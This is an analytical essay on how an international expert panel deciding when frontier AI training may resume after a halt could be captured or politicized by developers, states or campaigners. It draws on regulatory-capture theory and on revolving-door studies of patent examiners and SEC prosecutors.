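# Capture and Politicization of an Expert Body That Decides When Frontier AI Training May Resume

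## What would the expert body decide, and who would want to steer it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day. Companies train these systems by using computers to adjust billions of a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model handles very large amounts of data well. Since 2023, a number of researchers and campaigners have argued that governments should agree to a temporary halt on training above a set scale or capability, because nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. Somebody would then have to decide when training may resume, whether fully, in stages or by exemption. Some proposals give a large part of this resumption decision to an international panel or agency of technical experts.

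No such expert body exists. If governments created one, its findings would affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and perhaps the balance between the United States and China, so companies, governments and campaigners would all have reason to try to influence it. Expert bodies in other fields have long faced the same pressure, and the resulting failures are usually called capture and politicization.

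### What a halt limits

Most proposals measure training by its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to make a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week for 10²² FLOP and about two years for 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover runs smaller than some already completed.

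Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued during a halt, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. This is why they also want to restrict some AI research. It also means that an expert body that left the threshold unchanged would, in effect, be deciding to allow more capable models.

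### Why end on a judgment and not on a date

A halt could run for a set number of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, grants that a fixed limit is easy to check and has good precedent in other treaties. But developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend its last stretch preparing to scale up, and the expiry date gives everyone with an interest a single moment to press governments. Scher and colleagues object more fundamentally that nobody knows how hard alignment is (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), so five years might or might not be enough. They would therefore end the halt based on conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligent systems, and strong controls on misuse.

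The best-known public demand takes the same form. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on such work, to end only when there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and when the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that they were not asking for a temporary pause, as campaigners had in 2023. The institute also released a US poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026)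 reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should build superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. A campaigning body's own poll deserves some caution, but the demand clearly has a following.

The wording leaves out who would declare the consensus. Scientists do not vote on such things, so somebody would have to choose whose opinion counts, how large a majority is broad, and what evidence the majority must have seen. Older treaties offer little help. Finke reviewed nuclear, naval, biological-weapons and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses. As a compromise, Finke recommends a fixed period and a new organization, set up at the start of that period, to work out by the end the conditions under which development would be safe.

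Finke also considers a standing council of experts, to which governments could give one of two jobs. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the halt. Or it could rule on whether a list of narrower technical problems has been solved, much as mathematicians judge proposed solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. An overall estimate leaves the council a great deal of discretion, and governments that weigh unemployment against extinction differently may reject the answer. A list of problems leaves it less discretion but shifts the dispute to whoever writes the list.

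### What a resumption decision could look like

The expert body could end the halt outright, which is the simplest way to resume training and probably the least likely. Finke expects a series of gradual increases in the compute threshold, and points out that a high enough threshold amounts to ending the agreement. The body could also approve a single training run after inspecting its code and data, or exempt a class of activity, such as medical models or self-driving cars, and let those runs exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for changed thresholds, approved runs and exemptions.

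Lifting the halt would make headlines worldwide and help every company with enough chips. Raising the threshold would most help companies that already own the hardware to reach it. Approving a single run would help one company, and the decision might appear in a technical annex that few people outside the industry read. An interested party could gain as much from a string of small permissions as from a full restart, and more if its competitors got none.

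The halts of 2026 involved no outside body. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Amodei, and that he would extend it if safety work fell short by January. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic set its own standard and will judge whether it has met it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, at what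 it called a "real competitive cost". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained to Fortune (2026) that the industry needed verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei now wants a law under which US regulators could block training runs they judge too risky. That would give national regulators a say over whether training resumes, but would not create an international body to decide.

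### Capture, politicization and their neighbours

Capture is a lasting shift in a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards an interested party, caused by that party's efforts. Politicization is bending an expert finding, or the choice of experts, to suit a government or a political cause. A state that packs a panel for a decade does both, while a minister who rewrites one report politicizes it without capturing the body.

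Suppose the expert body clears a very large training run and the resulting model turns out to be dangerous. This is honest error if the testers used the best available methods and missed the hazard. It is political oversight if the member governments read the experts' warning, published it, and allowed the run anyway because they thought the economic gain was worth the risk. The governments may have chosen badly, but the experts' finding is unchanged and voters know whom to blame. It is ordinary lobbying if the developer submitted a long technical argument that convinced the panel on its merits.

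A decision to let a developer resume training would be a sign of capture if the panel kept approving that developer's runs on evidence it would not have accepted from anyone else, because panel members hoped to work for the developer or depended on its staff to explain the tests. The same decision would be politicized if a government had replaced two sceptical members a month before the vote.

It is harder here than in most fields for outsiders to tell a captured decision from an independent one, because people disagree about where the public interest lies. Someone who thinks the halt should have ended years ago will see capture in every extension. It helps to set aside the merits of the decision and ask whether the body would have decided the same way, on the same evidence, if the party concerned had had no hold over it.

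People already use the term more loosely in public debate. UA.News describes regulatory capture as a market leader writing its industry's rules to keep competitors out, and reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing this by spreading fear. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, saying that real capture works slowly and mostly out of public view, while the argument over AI rules is taking place in public, before voters who are wary of the industry. His description of an open debate fits the early stage, when legislatures write the rules, better than the stage years later when a technical panel approves training runs one at a time.

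### What each party stands to gain

Developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, would want to resume training soon. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written in October before the listing, cites reports that the company had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The commitment figures are second-hand, and a halt on training would not idle all of that hardware, at least under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would let companies keep running existing models. But if the reports are right, Anthropic would owe about $410 billion whatever the expert body decided. The article also warns that once pension and index funds hold such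 shares, a large class of investors will join the companies in fighting any slowdown.

The market's first reaction did not support this. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But the company chose the delay itself and limited it to six weeks, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to an open-ended halt under someone else's control. Another of Anthropic's measures may be better evidence of the pressure. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors who want fast releases, though competition would also explain it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies'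 position in its title. They might all be better off slowing together, but each loses ground by slowing alone.

A developer could also want the halt to continue. Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a halt began while one of them was ahead, that company could keep selling the best model while nobody else was allowed to train a better one, and its lead of months would become a lead of years. It would benefit most if the body approved its own run and nobody else's. Such proposals have already met with suspicion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. But I know of no evidence that any company has sought a halt to protect its lead. If anything, Anthropic's delay suggests the opposite, since it held back alone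 while its rivals were free to train.

The choice of test matters to developers too. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out the idea that companies should have to prove their safeguards before passing each new level of capability. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI favours measuring those levels partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes comparison difficult. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose this measure to benefit itself, but if an expert body adopted one company's version, that company would understand the test better than anyone else.

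States care about how far ahead or behind they are in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and Amodei at six to twelve. That lead would shrink under a shared limit, and Scher and colleagues list its loss among the drawbacks of their plan. The trailing state therefore has reason to prolong the halt, and the leading state has reason to end it early, or to keep it strict for its rival while winning exemptions for its own laboratories. President Trump expressed the leading state's view after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Both states might also want an early restart if a country outside the agreement began to catch up with them.

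A committed camp is a network of people who share a settled view on whether AI development should go on, and who also share funders, employers or training. Some people hold that certain levels of AI should never exist, and for them no evidence could justify a restart. Finke foresees that such an actor might spend resources to keep a halt in place even after safe development had become possible. A camp with the opposite conviction, that delay causes deaths, reduces prosperity or hands the future to dictatorships, would seek thresholds so high and exemptions so wide that the halt restricted nobody. Amodei, who wants to slow down, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. People on either side can believe that millions of lives depend on the answer, which gives them a motive to bias a finding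 even if they may gain no money from the decision.

One person can belong to more than one of these groups. Axios quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and calling for a coordinated slowdown. A panel member with that background would have a financial interest in an early restart but would also believe in slowing down.

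A party that wanted to steer the expert body could do so in five ways. It could use personal ties to members who used to work for a developer or hope to. It could exert influence through whoever pays for the body and its research. It could try to shape who sits on the body and who can remove them. It could also try to control which questions the body answers, by what test and by what date. Finally, developers could limit the information the experts get, because they own the models and the training records, and the experts can judge only what they see.

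## What does the theory of regulatory capture predict for such a body?

Economists and political scientists have studied for more than fifty years why public bodies drift towards the interests they oversee, mostly in national agencies that license, price or inspect an industry with many firms. Their theories suggest that a few AI developers would start with a large advantage over the public in influencing the body, but would probably get only part of what they wanted. They also suggest that outsiders would find it very hard to prove that anything had gone wrong.

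### Why small groups beat large ones

The modern theory starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which Stigler argued that industries usually seek and get their own regulation, and that the rules then work mostly for their benefit. He was attacking the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public.

Stigler's explanation rests on what each side has at stake. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year when he wrote, or about $25 for each American. Hardly anyone would spend an evening learning about oil quotas to save $25, or change a vote over them when the same vote also settles taxes, schools and war. A refiner had far more at stake and could afford lobbyists and campaign donations. Stigler thought the public would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but there was no such vote. A politician who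 refused favours to ten industries would make ten determined enemies and earn little gratitude from everyone else.

Small groups are also easier to organise. A refiner gains from a quota whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each would rather let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Stigler admitted that he had no proper theory of free riding and only conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. If he was right, AI developers are about as well placed to lobby as an industry can be, because only a handful could afford the largest training runs and each would gain enough from a restart to lobby alone.

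The public would bear the danger if the expert body cleared an unsafe model, and would lose new medicines or higher incomes if it blocked a safe one. But each person's stake is small or hard to see, and no trade association represents people who only want the body to decide correctly.

Stigler also argued that a powerful industry usually asks the state to keep newcomers out rather than for cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously. A halt on frontier training restricts entry more tightly than either licensing system did, and a developer with the only exemption would be better protected from rivals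 than any airline was.

His trucking example also shows how a technical limit can favour one industry over another. By the early 1930s every US state capped the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. States tended to set lower weight limits where rail journeys were short, since trucks threatened the railways most there, and higher ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. A compute threshold is a similar rule, because it looks technical but also decides who may compete.

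Another of Stigler's tests was less successful and gives only thin support for a claim about industries in general. He expected large and urban occupations to win licensing laws earliest, but more than half of his estimates for eleven occupations were not statistically significant.

George Stigler thought that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, for favouring the railways was like criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that appeals to the commissioners' consciences would not help. The commission would change only if its political support changed and commissioners' rewards stopped depending on their services to the carriers. On this view, an oath of impartiality would do little to keep an expert body independent. Who appoints the members, who pays them and where they can work afterwards would matter much more.

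### Why capture usually stops part of the way

Stigler's industries seem to win outright. Sam Peltzman, also at the University of Chicago, turned the argument into a mathematical model and found that they should not. In the model of Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the regulator wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

N is the number of voters and n the number who gain from a policy. The chance that a winner supports the regulator is f, and the chance that a loser opposes him is h.

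Suppose a policy benefits 50 voters out of 1,000, and 90% of them support the regulator for it, which gains him 45 votes. If 4% of the 950 losers notice and object, he loses 38 votes, so the policy is still a net gain. If 5% object, he loses 47.5, more than he gained. Opposition from a small share of a large group can outweigh support from most of a small group, and more losers notice as the winners take more. So the regulator stops when giving the winners one more dollar would lose him as many votes as it gains. Peltzman showed that this point always comes before the winners have taken everything they could, and he concluded that members of a government-run cartel earn less than they would if they could run it themselves.

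A regulator can also treat people within a group differently. Some customers may receive a subsidy, and some producers may help pay for it, if that is the easiest way to reduce opposition. Stigler had noticed something similar in the oil quotas, which allowed the smallest refiners imports equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

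For a halt, this makes a sudden full restart less likely, because it would provoke the most opposition. A developer could more easily get a higher threshold, an exemption, or one approved run that few people read about. The package might include something for a university consortium or a small member state, to make it easier to defend. In Peltzman's model, anything that raises h, the share of losers who notice and object, reduces what an interested party can get. Publishing every approval together with the evidence for it would raise h with little effort.

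### What it would cost to buy an expert's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) gives information a larger role. In its model, the legislature wants good regulation but knows little about the industry, while the agency knows more. For example, if the agency learns that a firm's costs are low and keeps quiet, the legislature lets the firm charge too much, and the firm can share the gain with the agency.

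The same reasoning applies to a safety test:

1. An expert tests a developer's model and the result is bad. She can report the result or hide it, but she cannot forge one.
2. If she hides it, the expert body lets training go on and the developer gains an amount G.
3. The developer would spend up to G on her silence, but it cannot simply hand over the money. The need for secrecy, the legal risk and the trouble of disguising a favour as a job or a grant all waste part of it. A favour that costs the developer $1 is therefore worth only 1/(1+c) dollars to her, where c stands for the waste.
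4. The most she can get for her silence is worth G/(1+c) to her. If money is all she cares about, she will report the result only if honest reporting pays at least that much.

If G is $1 billion and c is 9, ten cents of each dollar reach her, and the body would have to pay her $100 million for a single bad test result. No group of governments is likely to budget for that. If c is 1, the reward would have to be $500 million. For a reward of $1 million to be enough, c would have to be 999, so the developer would waste $999 for every dollar that reached her. These numbers are illustrative, but $1 billion is a reasonable guess at G for a company that has reportedly committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

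The model leaves out conscience. Many scientists would refuse any sum to hide a dangerous result, and if an expert would need at least $20 million to overcome her scruples, the necessary reward falls from $100 million to $80 million. But a $100 million reward for reporting danger will also produce false alarms if experts can exaggerate results or choose among several ways to run a test.

Since rewards alone cannot protect a body with stakes this high, its designers would also have to make it harder for developers to give favours. The obvious favour is a job, and a developer that hires a former panel member gets a capable employee in return for the salary, so little of the favour is wasted and c may be close to zero. A cooling-off period raises c because the expert will value a job less if it comes later and the company may not keep its promise. Whether regulators in fact go easy on future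 employers is a question for the empirical studies of the revolving door.

The designers could also make sure that several people see the evidence. Suppose ten experts each hold a copy of the bad result, and a single reward goes to whoever reports it, split if several do. Any one of them could claim the whole reward by reporting alone, so the developer has to outbid the full reward for each of the ten. With the same G and c, a reward of $10 million is now as effective as one of $100 million was before. This saving depends on the ten having separate interests. If they all hope to work for the same company, its reputation for looking after friendly panel members will influence all of them at once, at no extra cost.

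Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what interest groups have at stake in the regulator's decisions. For an expert body, that would favour letting training resume in small steps rather than all at once, so that a developer would gain less by hiding any one result. But part of the gain from a small step is the chance of taking the next one, and many small decisions give an interested party many attempts to influence the body.

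*The politics of government decision-making* also finds that an interest group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how much more the industry knows than the legislature. This departs from Stigler, and the summary of another version of the paper rejects the idea that the group with the highest willingness to pay captures the regulator. Information also matters, and during a halt it gives the developer an advantage. A developer that wants to hide a bad result may need to silence only the experts who saw it. A party that wants the halt to continue would have to hide a good result, but the developer has its own copy and a strong reason to publish it.

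### How few votes it takes

Even if the expert body sees all the evidence, an interested party can change its decision by swaying members' votes. Suppose the body has 15 members and needs 10 votes to resume training. If 7 members favour resumption on the merits, the halt should continue, but a party that wins over 3 more restarts training. If 11 favour it, training should resume, but a party that turns 2 of them keeps the halt in place.

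| Members in favour on the merits | Proper outcome | Votes that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Halt continues | 5 |
| 7 | Halt continues | 3 |
| 9 | Halt continues | 1 |
| 10 | Training resumes | 1 |
| 11 | Training resumes | 2 |
| 13 | Training resumes | 4 |

A two-thirds rule protects against a rash restart but also makes a restart easier to block. Approving one takes 10 votes, so six members who always vote no could block every restart. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one fears a rash restart more than an unnecessarily long halt. The default outcome matters as much as the threshold. If the halt lapsed on a fixed date unless 10 members voted to extend it, the same rule would favour the developers, because six members could end the halt.

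The margin also affects how much a developer can offer for each vote. A developer that stands to gain $1 billion and needs one vote can spend all of it on one person, who receives $100 million of value if c is 9. If it needs three votes, each person's share falls to about $33 million. Secret ballots would make votes harder still to buy, because the developer could not check how members voted. But they would also hide who had voted against the evidence.

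Capture in the usual sense requires a lasting pattern, so one swung vote would not qualify. But a decision to resume training may be impossible to reverse, so a single swung vote could do similar harm.

### Influence without a bargain

In all of these models, somebody wants votes or money. James Kwak, a law professor, thinks such accounts are incomplete because a regulator can also sincerely come to see things as the industry does. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they regard as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people in their social networks. He calls the result cultural capture. It works through unstated shared assumptions and can produce the same decisions as a bribe.

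Some of his evidence comes from psychology and economics experiments. Officer trainees in the Swiss army, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another experiment, the researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact almost at random, and the stars received better offers in a bargaining game. These experiments show that people favour their own group and defer to status even when they have nothing to gain, though a laboratory game is very different from a regulator's office.

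Kwak's main case is US bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often negotiating with people much like themselves, later in their careers. He also describes a bank executive who mistook a stranger in a meeting for one of the new consumer-protection officials. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied, and named the agency that regulated the bank. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency. Its staff probably joined with strong views about protecting the environment, and critics more often accuse it of leaning towards environmental groups.

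The expert body could come to favor either developers or the halt. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for developers, studied with people who do, or hope to work for one. Status in the field tends to follow access to the most capable systems, so a panel member from a modestly funded university may defer to a developer's chief scientist even when the chief scientist has no better evidence. But if the body recruits mainly people who joined the field because they worried about catastrophe, they may already be committed to the halt.

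Cultural capture is hard to prove. Critics asked how anyone could show that it happens, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded the point, since every regulatory decision has several possible causes. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. A panel member who accepts a developer's safety argument may admire the developer or may have found the argument sound. Kwak still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore cultural capture just because nobody can test for it, since a government that guards only against bribery leaves other channels of influence open.

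### What would count as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard think scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require three things from anyone who makes the charge:

- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
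- action by the special interest, taken with the intent to bring the shift about and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive and gained from a policy is not enough to prove capture. In an 1892 letter often quoted as evidence, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one man's forecast and cannot establish how the commission then behaved. They think airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest to meeting all three tests in the United States. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines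 caused the policy.

They also criticize formal models, including those in a later book by Laffont and Tirole, for not being tested against real agencies and for poorly fitting the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call the weakness of the evidence an open secret and note that the leading legal scholar Richard Posner was already complaining in 1974 that research on capture had not been systematic.

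In their own volume, they examine a range of mostly American agencies and find that industry influence was far from complete in each. They therefore separate weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation or with a wholly new policy and agency. A captured expert body could fall into the strong category fairly easily. If it certified dangerous runs as safe, governments and the public might relax precautions they would otherwise have kept. They also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. A developer could seek a weaker halt, which would be corrosive capture, or a halt that bound only its competitors, which would be Stigler's kind, where regulation keeps newcomers out.

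An investigator applying the three tests to a resumption decision would first need a standard for safe resumption written before the dispute. Without one, every faction can define the public interest as whatever it wanted. She would then need the evidence behind earlier decisions, to see whether the body had treated one developer more leniently than another, and records of contacts, job offers and payments. The body could be required to publish or keep all of these from its first day. The same tests would apply to campaigners, because Carpenter and Moss accept that activists who value safety more than the public does can also capture a regulator.

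Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Their standard is reasonable for historians, but people designing an expert body can forbid panel members from taking a developer's money without proving that the money would have changed a vote.

### What AI policy specialists reported in 2024

The closest evidence about AI comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition covers more cases than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not make intent a separate test.

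In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 semi-structured interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with specialists in AI policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, and ten with people at advocacy groups, foundations and think tanks, four of these in Europe. They asked about the proper goals of regulation and the aims of industry, then showed each interviewee a table of ways to exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

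| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that industry would get rules that were too weak, or none at all. That is closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against newcomers that Stigler described. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The revolving door was not among the six channels they mentioned most often, although it dominates the popular idea of capture.

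The counts show what informed people suspected, but not whether any channel changed a decision. The table of mechanisms probably prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees through expertise, searches and personal referrals, and contacted nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the people who do the influencing had no chance to describe or dispute it. They defend the sample size on the grounds that few people worked in the field and that other interview studies stopped finding new themes after a similar number of interviews. That defense is fair for a list of possible channels, but not for a ranking of them. Interviewees also differed on the goal of AI regulation. They named 14 public-interest aims, and the only one that most of them shared, preventing harm, came up in 15 interviews. In early 2024 they were describing arguments about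 legislation, and no technical panel was then deciding on individual training runs.

### An international body with two dominant states

AI has the features that theorists associate with capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and an industry that knows more than its regulators, who have to seek expertise from companies with an interest in the outcome. An expert body that had to test a new kind of model every few months would face all three.

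As Stigler's conjecture suggests, a small number of developers can easily organise to influence the body, or act alone. But competitors also understand one another's work, and a developer still waiting for approval has good reason to point out flaws in a rival's tests. That check would weaken if several developers were seeking approval on similar evidence, since each would then prefer a lenient standard.

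The body would face pressure from other groups as well as from AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It expects pressure from the many groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. Some of these groups would welcome a longer halt, and a body that watched only for influence from developers would miss theirs.

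The largest difference is that members of an international panel do not stand for election. Peltzman's regulator limits favors to industry because the people harmed by them can vote. Public anger would reach panel members only through governments, and many of the people at risk would have no government with real influence over the panel. Campaign money, the usual means of influence in Stigler's theory, would also be less useful because panel members have no campaigns to finance. Developers would have to influence members through their careers and friendships, or through the governments that appoint them.

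Those governments are also a problem for Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the legislature wants to know the truth and would reward an agency for telling it. A state whose own company leads the field may prefer that a bad result stay hidden, and a trailing state may want a good one hidden. Paying experts for honesty does not work if the governments paying them don't want the truth, and governments can also put pressure on experts through appointments and dismissals. The best protection left may be the rivalry between the two dominant states, because each would want to see evidence against the other's developers. That protection would fail if both were eager to resume training, for example because a country outside the agreement was catching up.

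## Do experts with ties to the industry decide differently?

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an expert hides a bad test result because a developer rewards her for it. A later job is probably the cheapest reward. Economists have found this behaviour among US patent examiners, nearly the opposite among securities prosecutors, and no sign of it among bank examiners. On the committees that advise on new drugs, the pattern depended on which companies had paid the adviser. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies looked at different ties and different kinds of decision.

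### Which rule reaches which tie

An expert may hope to work for a developer later, feel loyal to one she used to work for, or have money at stake through shares, grants or consulting fees. The usual remedies are a cooling-off period, recusal (standing aside from a case) and divestment (selling the shares), each of which works on only some of these ties.

| Tie | Cooling-off period | Recusal | Sale of shares |
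|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of a future job | Makes the job later and less certain | Helps only once she is talking to a particular employer | No effect |
| Loyalty to a past employer | No effect | Covers that employer's cases, but not a general sympathy with the industry | No effect, unless she kept shares |
| Present money | No effect | Covers the payer's cases | Ends a stake in shares, but not grants or fees |

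According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, US federal law bars former officials from representing private clients in matters they handled in office, imposes a cooling-off period on senior ones, and requires officials to recuse themselves while they negotiate for a job.

The American cooling-off period is narrower than it sounds. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. For a year he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients, but he could advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, as *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), pointed out. A rule like this limits what a former official can do with her contacts but hardly affects the salary she was hoping for, so it would barely raise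 c, the waste that protects against favours in Laffont and Tirole's model.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide which inventions deserve a patent. Most inventors apply through law firms, which often hire former examiners at much higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical units, so examiners cannot simply pick the easy cases from firms they like.

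Depending on the statistical controls, patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a gap of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The average application had a 63% chance of being granted.

Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks that count against the possibility that examiners granted a firm patents and later joined it because they admired it. Examiners were also lenient to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, by about 5 points, as one would expect if they did not yet know who would hire them. Leniency towards the eventual employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 in years of strong growth. Departing examiners also favoured firms near the universities where they had studied, which is where they tended to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such preference.

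The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Examination usually narrows a patent by adding about 65 qualifying words to its shortest independent claim, but examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer for their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think this required a bargain. Examiners may just avoid annoying people they are about to ask for a job.

An effect of this size could matter a lot on a panel. If each member of the 15-member body independently had a 63% chance of voting to approve a given run, the run would get the required 10 votes about half of the time. If hope of a job added 8.5 points to every member's chance, the run would pass about 76% of the time, but if it swayed only three members, the run would pass about 55% of the time. This is only an illustration, since patent grants are very different from votes on AI training. Still,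 the result depends heavily on whether members share the same hope, which they might, because a handful of developers hire from a small field.

### Prosecutors who gained from toughness

Future employers may value skill more than leniency, which would give officials reason to work hard and show their ability by winning difficult cases. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) compare this account with the usual suspicion that officials go easy on industry to get jobs. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

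The study measured an SEC lawyer's toughness by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won more than other lawyers, but the two groups did not differ on the other two measures. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of this specialization was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

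On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many SEC alumni. Connections are probably worth more than skill in both situations.

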